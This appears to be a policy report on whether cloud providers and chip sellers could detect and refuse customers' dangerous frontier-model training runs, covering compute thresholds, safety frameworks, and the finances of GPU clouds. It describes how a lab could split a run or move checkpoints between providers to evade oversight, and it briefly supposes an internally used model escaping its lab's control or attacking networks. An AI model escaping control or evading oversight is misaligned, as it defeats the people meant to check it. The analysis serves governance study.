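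Several laws use such totals to decide which models face extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order also required developers to report runs above 10²⁶, but the government rescinded it in January 2025. The cluster in the example would pass the EU threshold in about three days and California's in 29.

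If a lab split the run equally among four providers, each would see about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold but nearly eight times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The lab would need 32 providers to keep each one's share below the EU threshold. Splitting the run would not change the lab's own legal duties, since both laws count all the computation that goes into a model.

Heim and colleagues argued that a threshold slightly above the largest existing models would make it impractical to avoid the threshold by splitting a run among providers, because the next generation would need about ten times as much computation and therefore more than ten providers. But the threshold of 10²⁶ operations dates from 2023, and a developer could keep a run three times that size below it at each provider by using four providers.

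In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that providers identify their customers, share data on large jobs and monitor the speed of computation as well as the total. They suggest flagging any customer that could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 2,600 of the chips in the example. Each of the four providers would be running 25,000 chips, so each could flag its share of the run without knowing about the others.

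That test would also flag many clusters that only serve models to customers. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect too many jobs than miss a dangerous one. They did not test their method on real workloads. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. At least ten companies supply AI capacity (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX, Fluidstack, Nebius, IREN and TensorWave), although some may not have a large enough cluster for frontier training.

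The parts of a split run also have to exchange updates, which leaves a trace in network traffic. Newer methods need far fewer exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet in a run whose parts synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If a run training a trillion-parameter model synchronised as often and sent two bytes per parameter, each exchange would move 2 terabytes, an average of about 7 gigabits per second over the 38 minutes. A provider could see that much data leaving its network but would need the other providers' help to learn what it was for. The providers could share that information, but agreeing together to refuse service to the lab could break competition law.

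A lab could also run the parts one after another, moving a checkpoint from provider to provider. If a provider cut a lab off halfway through a run, the lab would move its checkpoint to another provider in the same way. Unless the two providers spoke to each other, the new one would see only the second half and might mistake it for a much smaller project.

### A large run is not necessarily dangerous

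Heim and colleagues argue that new abilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that take a lot of computation to train. A provider can therefore reasonably use the size of a training run to help decide which few customers to ask questions about.

But two runs of the same size can carry different risks. One lab might use 100,000 chips to train a model that makes videos, while another uses the same number to train an agent that attacks computer networks. Their bills would be identical, and their power and network use might be similar. The 2023 executive order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A provider could measure the operations, but it would need to know what the data were to tell which threshold applied.

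Smaller runs can be dangerous too. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both the EU and California thresholds. A lab can also give an existing model a dangerous skill with a short period of extra training.

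Suppose that on day 30 of the 90-day run, the lab tests its latest checkpoint and finds that the model can break into well-defended company networks. The provider's records for day 30 would look almost the same as those for day 29, with the chips just as busy and power use following the same pattern.

A provider may see some dangers directly. If the model started attacking computers outside the lab, the provider might notice unusual connections from a cluster that normally sends little to the internet, possibly before the lab did. But those connections would reveal only what the model had already tried to do over the provider's network, not what it was capable of.

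### Who could supply the missing evidence?

The lab's own tests are the best source of information, because the lab can test each checkpoint during the run. In the example, it would know about the danger 60 days before the run ends. But managers who have decided to continue have little reason to tell a supplier that might object. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those reports go to public authorities, not to the cloud provider, and a worrying test result may not count as an incident.

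Outside evaluators depend on the lab for access, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from warning a supplier. They often receive a model shortly before its release, when the main training run is over, so their findings are more likely to affect the next run than the current one.

An employee could reach the provider fastest, since an engineer who saw the test result on day 30 could write to it that evening. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report them to a cloud provider, so the engineer would be taking a considerable personal risk.

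The provider could use its own records to check parts of the engineer's story. If the engineer said the lab had paused the run for two days and then secretly restarted it, power and network data would probably show whether that was true. The data would not show whether the model could break into company networks. To check that, the provider would have to ask the lab for the test results or find an expert who could judge the engineer's evidence.

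Public incidents usually come too late to stop a training run, because most people only encounter a model once it is finished. They can still change how a provider treats a customer. In 2025, for example, press reports led Microsoft to review an Israeli military customer's use of its cloud.

Confidential computing might give a provider earlier evidence without exposing the lab's secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how customers could use it to prove specific facts about their work. The lab would run an agreed safety test inside the protected part of the hardware. The hardware would then sign a statement recording the test program, a digital fingerprint of the model and the result. The provider could check the signature without seeing the model.

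Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated such methods in commercial use. A signed statement would prove that the lab had run the test, but not that the test was good enough to find the danger. The provider would also need to confirm that the fingerprint belonged to the latest checkpoint and not an older, safer one. A lab that expected a bad result could refuse to run the test unless its contract required it.

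## Do the cloud companies' own safety commitments cover what their customers train?

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have each published a frontier safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests its most advanced models for and what it does when it finds them. The frameworks cover models that the companies make themselves, but not models that customers train on their machines or chips. The main agreements and laws on frontier AI have the same gap, because they give duties to the company that develops a model and not to the one that supplies the computers.

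### Which models do the frameworks cover?

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". It covers another company's model only if Microsoft "substantially fine-tunes" it, which means giving it extra training that takes more than a third as much computation as the original model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much the original took, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Coverage depends on who does the training, so the framework would not apply if a start-up rented Microsoft's machines and gave the same model the same extra training.

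Amazon limits its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, to "frontier models developed by Amazon". In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD, Amazon describes the safety framework as its way of classifying risks in its Nova models. It has since begun to scale back several of those models to concentrate on a new frontier effort, according to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). The safety framework's wording would also cover the new models, but not Anthropic's, even though Amazon runs a campus for that lab.

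Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) defines frontier models as those whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". The word "other" implies that only Google's own models count. Neither the scope section nor the glossary mentions models that cloud customers train, although Google supplies Anthropic with TPUs.

Nvidia's position is odder, because the company had no frontier models in development when it published its framework. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) covers "our advanced AI models". Its list of Nvidia's main AI products includes model files, software packages that contain a model, online services that run models, and AI systems inside robots or vehicles, but not chips. A frontier model would fall into the highest of five risk categories, and an independent committee, such as Nvidia's ethics committee,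 would have to approve a detailed assessment of it. The framework does not require any assessment before Nvidia sells 100,000 chips to another lab.

Applying these frameworks to customers would not always stop a dangerous run, because the companies make different promises about their own unfinished models. Microsoft tests its models during training and promises to pause development if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Amazon also tests during training, but promises only to hold back the finished model until it has appropriate safeguards. Google requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model to outsiders, but it allows training to continue on a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability as long as the model's parameters are adequately secured against theft.

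The promises are also modest by outside reviewers' standards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against a list of criteria. On the treatment of risks, the median score was 21%, and a framework combining the best commitments from every company would have scored only 54%. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

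### Do any agreements or laws cover compute providers?

The frameworks grew out of promises that companies made as developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which its models' risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. They also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. Nvidia joined later.

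The commitments did not mention customers' training, although the cloud companies' role in it was well known. Amazon had described AWS as a place both to train models and to host finished ones in its *AI Safety Summit* submission to the British government the year before. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published frameworks. The GPU clouds CoreWeave and Nebius are not among them.

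The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A cloud provider is not the provider, in this sense, of a model that its customer trains. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, uses the same definition. Its safety chapter explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act does not oblige the cloud company to stop the machines.

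California's SB 53 likewise applies to the company that trains, or starts to train, a very large model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down that customer's machines promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 contains no similar duties. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity, but did not require them to check what customers trained there.

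The scope of the law also affects the voluntary frameworks. Microsoft writes in its change log that it aligned its framework's scope with regulations in February 2026, and it names the laws of the EU, California and New York. If one of those laws had covered renting out training clusters, Microsoft would have had a reason to widen its framework.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026, is the newest agreement. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

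- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The third and fourth layers could produce evidence that a supplier lacks, since an auditor might find that a lab had ignored its own tests. But the auditor would report to the lab's board, so a supplier would learn of the finding only if someone passed it on.

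The accord also includes the sentence "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Three signatories supply other labs: Google, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. The sentence makes each company responsible for what it develops but does not mention what it rents out or sells.

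Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that the accord set no penalties and no timeline, though the White House has since announced deadlines. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

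### Hosting a finished model and renting out machines for training

Cloud companies check some models they did not make. AWS sells access to other companies' models through a catalogue called Bedrock, and in mid-2026 it was preparing to resume offering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 there. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by its security chief, Amy Herzog, describes how the company's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses, worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections. One of these protections switches the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a request looks dangerous.

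Anthropic had reason to cooperate with AWS because both companies wanted to sell the model. AWS also had a finished model that it could test with questions and attacks. AWS has neither advantage when it rents out machines for training.

| | Hosting a finished model | Renting out machines for training |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider can examine | A working model | Bills, power and network traffic, unless the lab shares more |
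| When it can act | Before it adds the model to its catalogue, or later by removing it | At any point in the run, if the contract allows |
| Effect of a refusal | The lab loses one sales channel but keeps the model | The lab loses the machines and may have to pause the run |
| Dangers it could miss | Those that arise before release, or from models the lab never offers for hosting | Those that leave no trace in the provider's records |

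A catalogue check would not catch a model that a lab keeps for its own use. For example, a lab might train a model to do AI research and run it only inside the company. That model could still escape the lab's control or help build a more dangerous successor.

Microsoft had an unusually close view of a customer's models in 2023, when OpenAI was developing them on Azure. In its response to that year's British safety summit, Microsoft (2023) described capability thresholds it had set with OpenAI. A model that crossed one triggered a joint review before its first release or its use in other products. The review was therefore tied to release, even though Microsoft also supplied the machines for training.

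Microsoft's current internal rules follow a similar division. Its new Responsible AI Standard has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, and distinguishes building a system from deploying it, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*. Renting a cluster to another lab doesn't fit either role well. Microsoft says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that it helps customers who build on its platforms to develop AI responsibly, but customers can decline this help.

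Government testing has also focused on release. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, xAI and other developers have agreed to let American and British institutes test their models before deployment.

### Should the frameworks cover customers?

The best argument for the present limit is that only the developer knows the model. The developer chooses the data, runs the tests and can change the training method. If both companies were responsible for the same model, each might also rely on the other to catch a problem.

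Customers also pay providers not to look at their work. Amazon writes in its framework that the staff who build and operate its data centres have no access to the software layers of the services that run there, and that its AI machines have built-in confidential computing. These protections make it harder for an intruder or a dishonest employee to steal a model. A provider that gave itself the power to inspect customers' models would weaken the protections and gain access to the secrets of competing labs. Labs would probably move to a provider that scrutinised them less.

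Critics of the limit can point to the companies' own definitions of unacceptable risk. One of Amazon's thresholds is a model that would help a moderately skilled person find valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them. Suppose Amazon and a customer each train such a model in the same Amazon data centre. Amazon's evaluators must report its own model to senior executives, including the chief security officer, and the company must withhold the model until it has adequate safeguards. Amazon's framework does not require anyone at the company to ask about the customer's model, even though it would be just as dangerous to the public and Amazon would have earned money from its training.

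Google writes in its framework that its safeguards will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", but the framework doesn't make such protection a condition for labs that train on its chips. Nvidia already considers how customers will use its products when it assesses its own models. For example, Simkin and colleagues rate object-recognition software as riskier in a hospital than in a shop. A chip seller could likewise treat a cluster for training frontier models as riskier than one for forecasting the weather.

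The arguments about knowledge and privacy are strong objections to a rule that would make Amazon test its customers' half-trained models, but they are much weaker when the facts are public. If a lab had promised to stop at a certain threshold, then announced that its model had crossed it and that training would continue, a provider could object without inspecting the lab's files. The provider could also hold the lab to its own promise rather than apply the provider's view of acceptable risk to a competitor.

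### Would a provider serve a lab that broke its own safety policy?

The closest public statements by suppliers' executives don't settle whether their safety commitments cover what customers train. Herzog wrote that AWS considers its responsibilities "to the Internet and society as a whole", but she was writing about releasing models, not renting out machines for training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned", according to Basu. That remark doesn't show whether he would refuse to sell chips to a lab that had lost that trust. Musk went furthest when he reserved the right to take machines back from a lab whose AI harms humanity. Under that wording, a lab that skipped a test it had promised to run but had not yet hurt anyone would keep its machines.

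California law may give a provider a stronger case for suspending service. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A large lab that continued a run in breach of its own framework could therefore be breaking the law. AWS and Google Cloud forbid illegal activity in their acceptable-use policies, so either could argue that the run violated its policy.

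This route has two large gaps. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave cannot suspend or terminate service over unlawful use. SB 53 does not require a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, so the start-up may have no safety policy to violate.

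## Can a GPU cloud afford to refuse its largest customer?

A GPU cloud can afford to turn away a large customer if it can quickly rent the same machines to someone else at a similar price. AI chips are scarce in December 2026, so it could probably find a new renter for a single cluster. Losing all of its largest customer's business would be much more dangerous, because GPU clouds borrow money to buy their chips and repay it with what customers pay them.

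### How GPU clouds sell capacity

On-demand customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time. A cloud company loses little by refusing one of them, since it could never count on the income. But CoreWeave sells very little this way. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that committed contracts produced 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Customers with committed contracts reserve machines for a fixed term, often several years. These contracts are usually take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the whole term even if the machines sit unused. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $98.8 billion of contracted service still to deliver, about a quarter of it more than four years away.

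Take-or-pay protects the cloud company if the customer changes its mind. It gives much less protection if the cloud company withdraws the machines, because a customer doesn't normally owe rent for machines it can't use. Under CoreWeave's contract with Meta, however, Meta has to cover the lost income if CoreWeave terminates because Meta broke the contract.

For the largest deals, a cloud company builds capacity for one customer. It leases a building, orders chips and installs a network before it receives most of the customer's payments. If the customer leaves, the cloud company still has to pay its landlord. At the end of March, CoreWeave owed $17 billion in future payments on operating leases already in force, which had an average of 11 years left. It had also signed leases worth at least another $40.7 billion that had not yet started.

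### Borrowing against a customer's promise

Few GPU clouds have enough cash to buy chips on this scale. CoreWeave had a net loss of $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). A long reservation helps the company borrow because lenders can see a signed promise of future income.

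For example, a CoreWeave subsidiary took out an $8.5 billion loan in March 2026, mainly to buy and install machines. It can draw the money in instalments until June 2027 and must repay it by March 2032. The amount it can draw depends partly on the price of the machines and on how far its projected income exceeds the loan payments. The lenders have first claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly all its assets. The subsidiary must also keep enough money in reserve to cover about three months of loan payments and operating expenses.

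This kind of loan costs CoreWeave less than borrowing on its general credit. In March, it reported an effective interest rate of 7% on this loan and 10% on its ordinary senior notes. On $8.5 billion, that difference comes to $255 million a year.

The lenders expect to be repaid from the customer's payments, so they care whether its contract survives. If CoreWeave cut the customer off, the reserve would cover about three months of costs. A default would then require the subsidiary to repay the loan early, and the lenders could use their claim on its shares to take it over. They would have a strong reason to switch the machines back on for the old customer if it was still willing to pay, so a refusal on safety grounds might last only until the lenders took control.

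The loan is non-recourse, so the lenders have only limited claims on the rest of CoreWeave. CoreWeave could therefore survive losing the subsidiary, but it would lose the machines and would probably pay more for its next loan.

CoreWeave has also borrowed against its contract with OpenAI. In July 2025 it arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for OpenAI, and by March 2026 it had drawn $1.7 billion. The loan is due in August 2030, and OpenAI's commitment to pay up to $11.9 billion runs until that October, according to a passage from CoreWeave's annual report in *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki. The lenders should therefore be repaid while OpenAI is still paying. OpenAI is a private company without a credit rating, according to the wiki, so the lenders already run the risk that it can't pay. If CoreWeave might also cut OpenAI off for safety reasons, the lenders would face a second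 risk, and they could ask for a higher interest rate or a promise that CoreWeave won't do so.

Newer loans may spread the risk more widely. In May 2026 CoreWeave arranged a $3.1 billion loan, which Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes as the first of its kind that investors can trade. Trading makes it easier to find lenders, but CoreWeave might struggle to persuade a large and changing group of them to accept a few months without income. Wheatley reports that CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts in November that new debt would be tied to a set of contracts. If each set covers several customers, CoreWeave could lose one and keep paying the lenders with income from the others.

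CoreWeave also relies on its customers for financing. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that customers advanced the company $2.1 billion in the third quarter and that it expected $9 billion in prepayments. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that most of the capital it needs in 2027 will come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. If CoreWeave cut off a customer that had paid in advance, it would probably have to return the unused money. Other labs might then refuse to pay in advance, or agree to do so only under contracts as protective as OpenAI's.

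### How much revenue comes from the largest customers?

US-listed companies usually disclose how much of their revenue comes from each customer that accounts for 10% or more of it, but they can use a label such as "Customer A" instead of the customer's name.

| Company | Quarter | Largest customer's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | January–March 2025 | 72% |
| CoreWeave | July–September 2025 | 67% |
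| CoreWeave | January–March 2026 | 45% |
| CoreWeave | April–June 2026 | 36% |
| CoreWeave | July–September 2026 | 30% |
| Nebius | July–September 2026 | 33% |
| SpaceX | July–September 2026 | 34.5% |

CoreWeave depends much less on one customer than it did in 2025, but its two largest customers still provided more than half of its revenue in the latest quarter. The second-largest provided 24%. Sean warns that CoreWeave may use the same letter to label different customers in different quarters, so the falling percentages don't prove that any one customer is buying less.

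Even 30% is a lot for a company with thin profits. It came to about $1.1 billion in the quarter, more than CoreWeave's $846 million interest bill. For all of 2026, CoreWeave expects about $1.3 billion in adjusted operating income, which leaves out interest and some other costs. If its largest customer had paid nothing that quarter and costs had stayed the same, CoreWeave would have lost most of that income.

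CoreWeave's backlog is the value of service that customers have agreed to buy but not yet received, so it shows how much future income is at stake. The largest customer accounted for about 85% of the backlog at the start of 2025, 50% by the middle of the year and no more than 35% by the autumn, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The backlog was then $55.6 billion. OpenAI had committed up to $22.4 billion in total, and Meta up to $14.2 billion in a new deal, according to CoreWeave's results for that quarter, published by Business Wire. By the third quarter of 2026 the backlog had reached $132.5 billion.

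SpaceX has moved in the opposite direction. Its largest customer supplied 34.5% of its revenue, up from 19.5% in the second quarter, and Cape Fear Advisors calculate that this customer paid about $5 billion in the third. The customer appears in SpaceX's filing only as "Customer B", but Bloomberg reported that it is Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. That makes Anthropic a bigger source of income for SpaceX than the US government.

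Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue will probably keep rising, because the rent it pays should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, or $9.3 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would then provide about half of the total.

SpaceX could still survive losing its largest customer more easily than CoreWeave could. Without Customer B, it would have had about $9.5 billion of revenue in the third quarter, some of it from rocket launches and its Starlink satellite internet service. Musk has argued that these other businesses make SpaceX safer than companies that only rent out AI chips, and that lenders have almost stopped financing those companies. SpaceX competes with them, so he has an interest in saying this, though CoreWeave still plans to borrow. But Wheatley reports that yields on some CoreWeave bonds recently passed 16%, which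 means investors see a serious risk that the company won't repay them.

### The cost of ending a contract

A simple formula gives the income a cloud company loses by ending a contract early and renting the machines to someone else:

Loss = mR + (R − R′)(T − m)

Here R is the old monthly fee, R′ is the new one, m is how many months the machines stand idle, and T is how many months are left on the old contract. The term mR is the rent lost while the machines are idle. The rest is the difference between the two fees over the remaining months. If the new customer pays more, that part is negative and reduces the loss.

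Suppose that a customer pays $200 million a month for a cluster and has 36 months left, so the remaining rent is $7.2 billion. If the cluster stands idle for three months and then earns $180 million a month, the calculation is:

3 × $200 million + $20 million × 33 = $1.26 billion

If the new customer pays $220 million instead, the higher rent brings in an extra $660 million. After subtracting the $600 million lost during the idle months, the cloud company gains $60 million.

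| Market | Idle months | New monthly fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe shortage | 1 | $220 million | Gain of $500 million |
| Shortage | 3 | $220 million | Gain of $60 million |
| Slightly weaker demand | 3 | $180 million | Loss of $1.26 billion |
| Glut | 9 | $120 million | Loss of $3.96 billion |

These figures are illustrative. They leave out any damages the cloud company would owe for breaking the contract, refunds of prepayments, the cost of adapting the machines for a new customer, and any increase in the company's borrowing costs.

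If the cluster sits idle for three months, the company needs a new fee of about $218 million to break even, 9% more than the old fee. Six idle months would raise the required increase to 20%.

The calculation changes near the end of a contract. With only six months left, three idle months and a new fee of $220 million, the formula gives a loss of $540 million, because the higher rent has little time to make up for the idle months. That overstates the true cost, because the cloud company would soon have needed a new customer anyway and might have had an idle period then.

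Suspending a contract is much cheaper for the cloud than terminating it, if the customer comes back. In the example, a one-month suspension would cost the cloud $200 million in rent. Refusing the customer's next order could cost almost nothing during a shortage, because another customer would rent the machines. A GPU cloud worried about a lab's training could therefore afford to refuse to sell it new capacity much more easily than to end an existing contract.

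The formula also covers only one cluster, and a cloud company's largest customer usually rents several. If a lab rented five clusters on the terms in the example and moved all its business elsewhere after losing one, the cloud company would lose $6.3 billion at a new fee of $180 million. It would also have to find customers for five clusters at once, so they would probably sit idle for longer than three months.

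A cloud company can run out of cash while its GPUs sit idle, because loan payments are due every month. This can happen even if a new customer at a higher fee may leave the company better off over three years. As of March 2026, CoreWeave owed $5.7 billion in principal payments due in 2027, plus interest. A large company with other income could wait for the better deal.

### Is compute scarce now?

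A GPU cloud loses less by refusing a customer during a shortage, because it can soon rent the machines to someone else, perhaps for a higher fee. During a glut, the machines may sit idle for many months and then earn less.

Compute is currently in short supply. In August, Intrator said that CoreWeave's near-term capacity "remains effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). The company's backlog was then $104 billion and grew by more than a quarter over the next three months. SpaceX relied on the same shortage when it told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's machines.

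That claim was easier to believe in June, when Anthropic's rent was $1.25 billion a month. The rent is now $3.1 billion, and to replace it SpaceX would need more than three new customers as large as Google, which pays it about $920 million a month, or about 20 as large as Reflection AI. Few companies that size are looking for compute, although SpaceX could also use some of the machines for its own models.

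A shortage also makes a refusal more effective. A lab that loses its machines has to compete for replacements in the same tight market, so its run may stop for longer. During a glut, the lab could move its checkpoint to another supplier within weeks, and the supplier that refused it would be left with idle machines. Refusing therefore costs a supplier less when the lab has fewer alternatives, which makes late 2026 a fairly good time to refuse.

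CoreWeave could probably replace its largest customer quickly, but it might not find a lender willing to cover the lost revenue in the meantime. Wheatley reports that its shares lost more than 40% of their value in the month before its November results, and the company wants to avoid issuing more unsecured debt at the yields investors now demand. A GPU cloud with less debt and several customers waiting would be in a much better position to refuse.

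Cloud companies are buying chips under agreements that run into the 2030s, and the shortage may end before then. If AI spending fell, many of them would be looking for customers at the same time. Demand could also fall if a lab's model caused a disaster and governments responded by restricting large training runs. A supplier that had cut off that lab would then be trying to rent out its machines when fewer customers wanted them.

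### Nvidia's guarantee and OpenAI's shares

CoreWeave has some protection against unsold capacity. According to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*, Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to other customers, in a $6.3 billion arrangement that runs until April 2032. This could shorten the idle period in the formula and set a minimum for the new fee.

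If CoreWeave refused its largest customer and found no replacement, Nvidia's guarantee would cover a little over a fifth of the lost income. Spread evenly over its term, the $6.3 billion guarantee is about $80 million a month, while the customer paid about $366 million a month in the third quarter of 2026. It is also unclear whether Nvidia would have to pay for machines left empty because CoreWeave cut off a paying customer, since the agreement is mainly meant to protect CoreWeave from weak demand.

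Nvidia has other reasons to want CoreWeave to keep its customers. It sells chips to CoreWeave and has bought $2 billion of its shares (Sacra, *Nvidia Anchors CoreWeave Expansion*). Nvidia has also begun to back GPU clouds' debt. In *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) argue that a GPU cloud needs capital, a data centre and a customer committed to buying the capacity. If Nvidia guarantees a loan, it takes on some of the lenders' risk from losing that customer.

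OpenAI's shares in CoreWeave have a smaller effect. CoreWeave gave OpenAI shares worth $350 million when they signed their contract in March 2025, about 3% of the $11.9 billion that OpenAI agreed to pay. In its accounts, CoreWeave describes the recipient only as a "strategic customer" and treats the shares as an incentive to sign the contract. CoreWeave probably could not recover the shares by ending the contract, so they should not affect its estimate of what a refusal would cost.

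The shares give OpenAI a reason to care about CoreWeave's survival. If OpenAI still holds them, a dispute that drove down CoreWeave's share price would cost it money. But OpenAI would lose far more from an interrupted training run than from a fall in the value of a $350 million stake. The shares are also unlikely to give it much control, because they carry one vote each, while another class of CoreWeave shares carries ten.

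Other customers have also invested in CoreWeave. Jane Street, a trading firm that rents capacity from it, put in $1 billion in 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*. CoreWeave relies on its customers for capital as well as rent, and it could lose both if it cut off a customer that was also an investor.

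## Do suppliers that invest in a lab gain a say over its training?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested billions of dollars in labs that rent machines from them, but no published term of these deals lets them stop a training run. Their influence over the labs comes mainly from supplying compute, and the known examples of its use concern products, sales and who runs the company.

### How the money returns to the investor

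In a typical deal, a cloud company buys shares in a lab or lends it money, and the lab promises to spend a certain amount on that company's cloud. The lab pays for its machines partly with this money, and the cloud company records the payments as revenue. Suppose a cloud company buys shares in a lab for $1 billion, and the lab spends all of that money on machines that cost the cloud company $600 million to provide. The cloud company has spent a net $600 million, but it has $1 billion of new revenue and owns the shares.

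The cloud company can also give the lab cloud credits instead of cash, which increases its power over the lab because the lab can't use credits to rent machines elsewhere after a cut-off. Broadcom's financing of Anthropic is similar. Rijo describes up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, that cover the rent on Anthropic's chips and never pay out cash. Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt.

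The main evidence on these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using company documents from before October 2024. The staff called the arrangement "circular spending". Internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the two. One cloud company noted that if its lab defaulted, it could resell the lab's capacity or use it itself. It could presumably do the same after cutting the lab off.

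The sums have grown since then, and the labs now promise to spend far more than they receive.

| Supplier and lab | Invested so far | Possible further investment | Lab's promised spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $11.9 billion | $1.1 billion | $250 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $13 billion | $20 billion | At least $110 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | At least $12.5 billion | $30 billion | At least $121.3 billion |

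The Microsoft figures come from 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, and most of the other investment figures from Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports Anthropic's minimum spending from its amended prospectus.

Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, Anthropic will have to get most of the $110 billion from other sources, mainly its customers and other investors. Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, but Sean notes that it pays only as the suppliers deliver.

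### Rights as a shareholder

Shareholders usually influence a company through votes and board seats. Anthropic's prospectus describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that has no vote except where the law requires one. These shares generally gain a vote only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a supplier that holds them cannot cast that vote.

According to Nolan, Amazon held $32 billion of non-voting preferred stock in Anthropic this spring and $42.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Google held about 14% of Anthropic, and its contract capped the stake at 15%. Rijo reports a 12% cap for Amazon.

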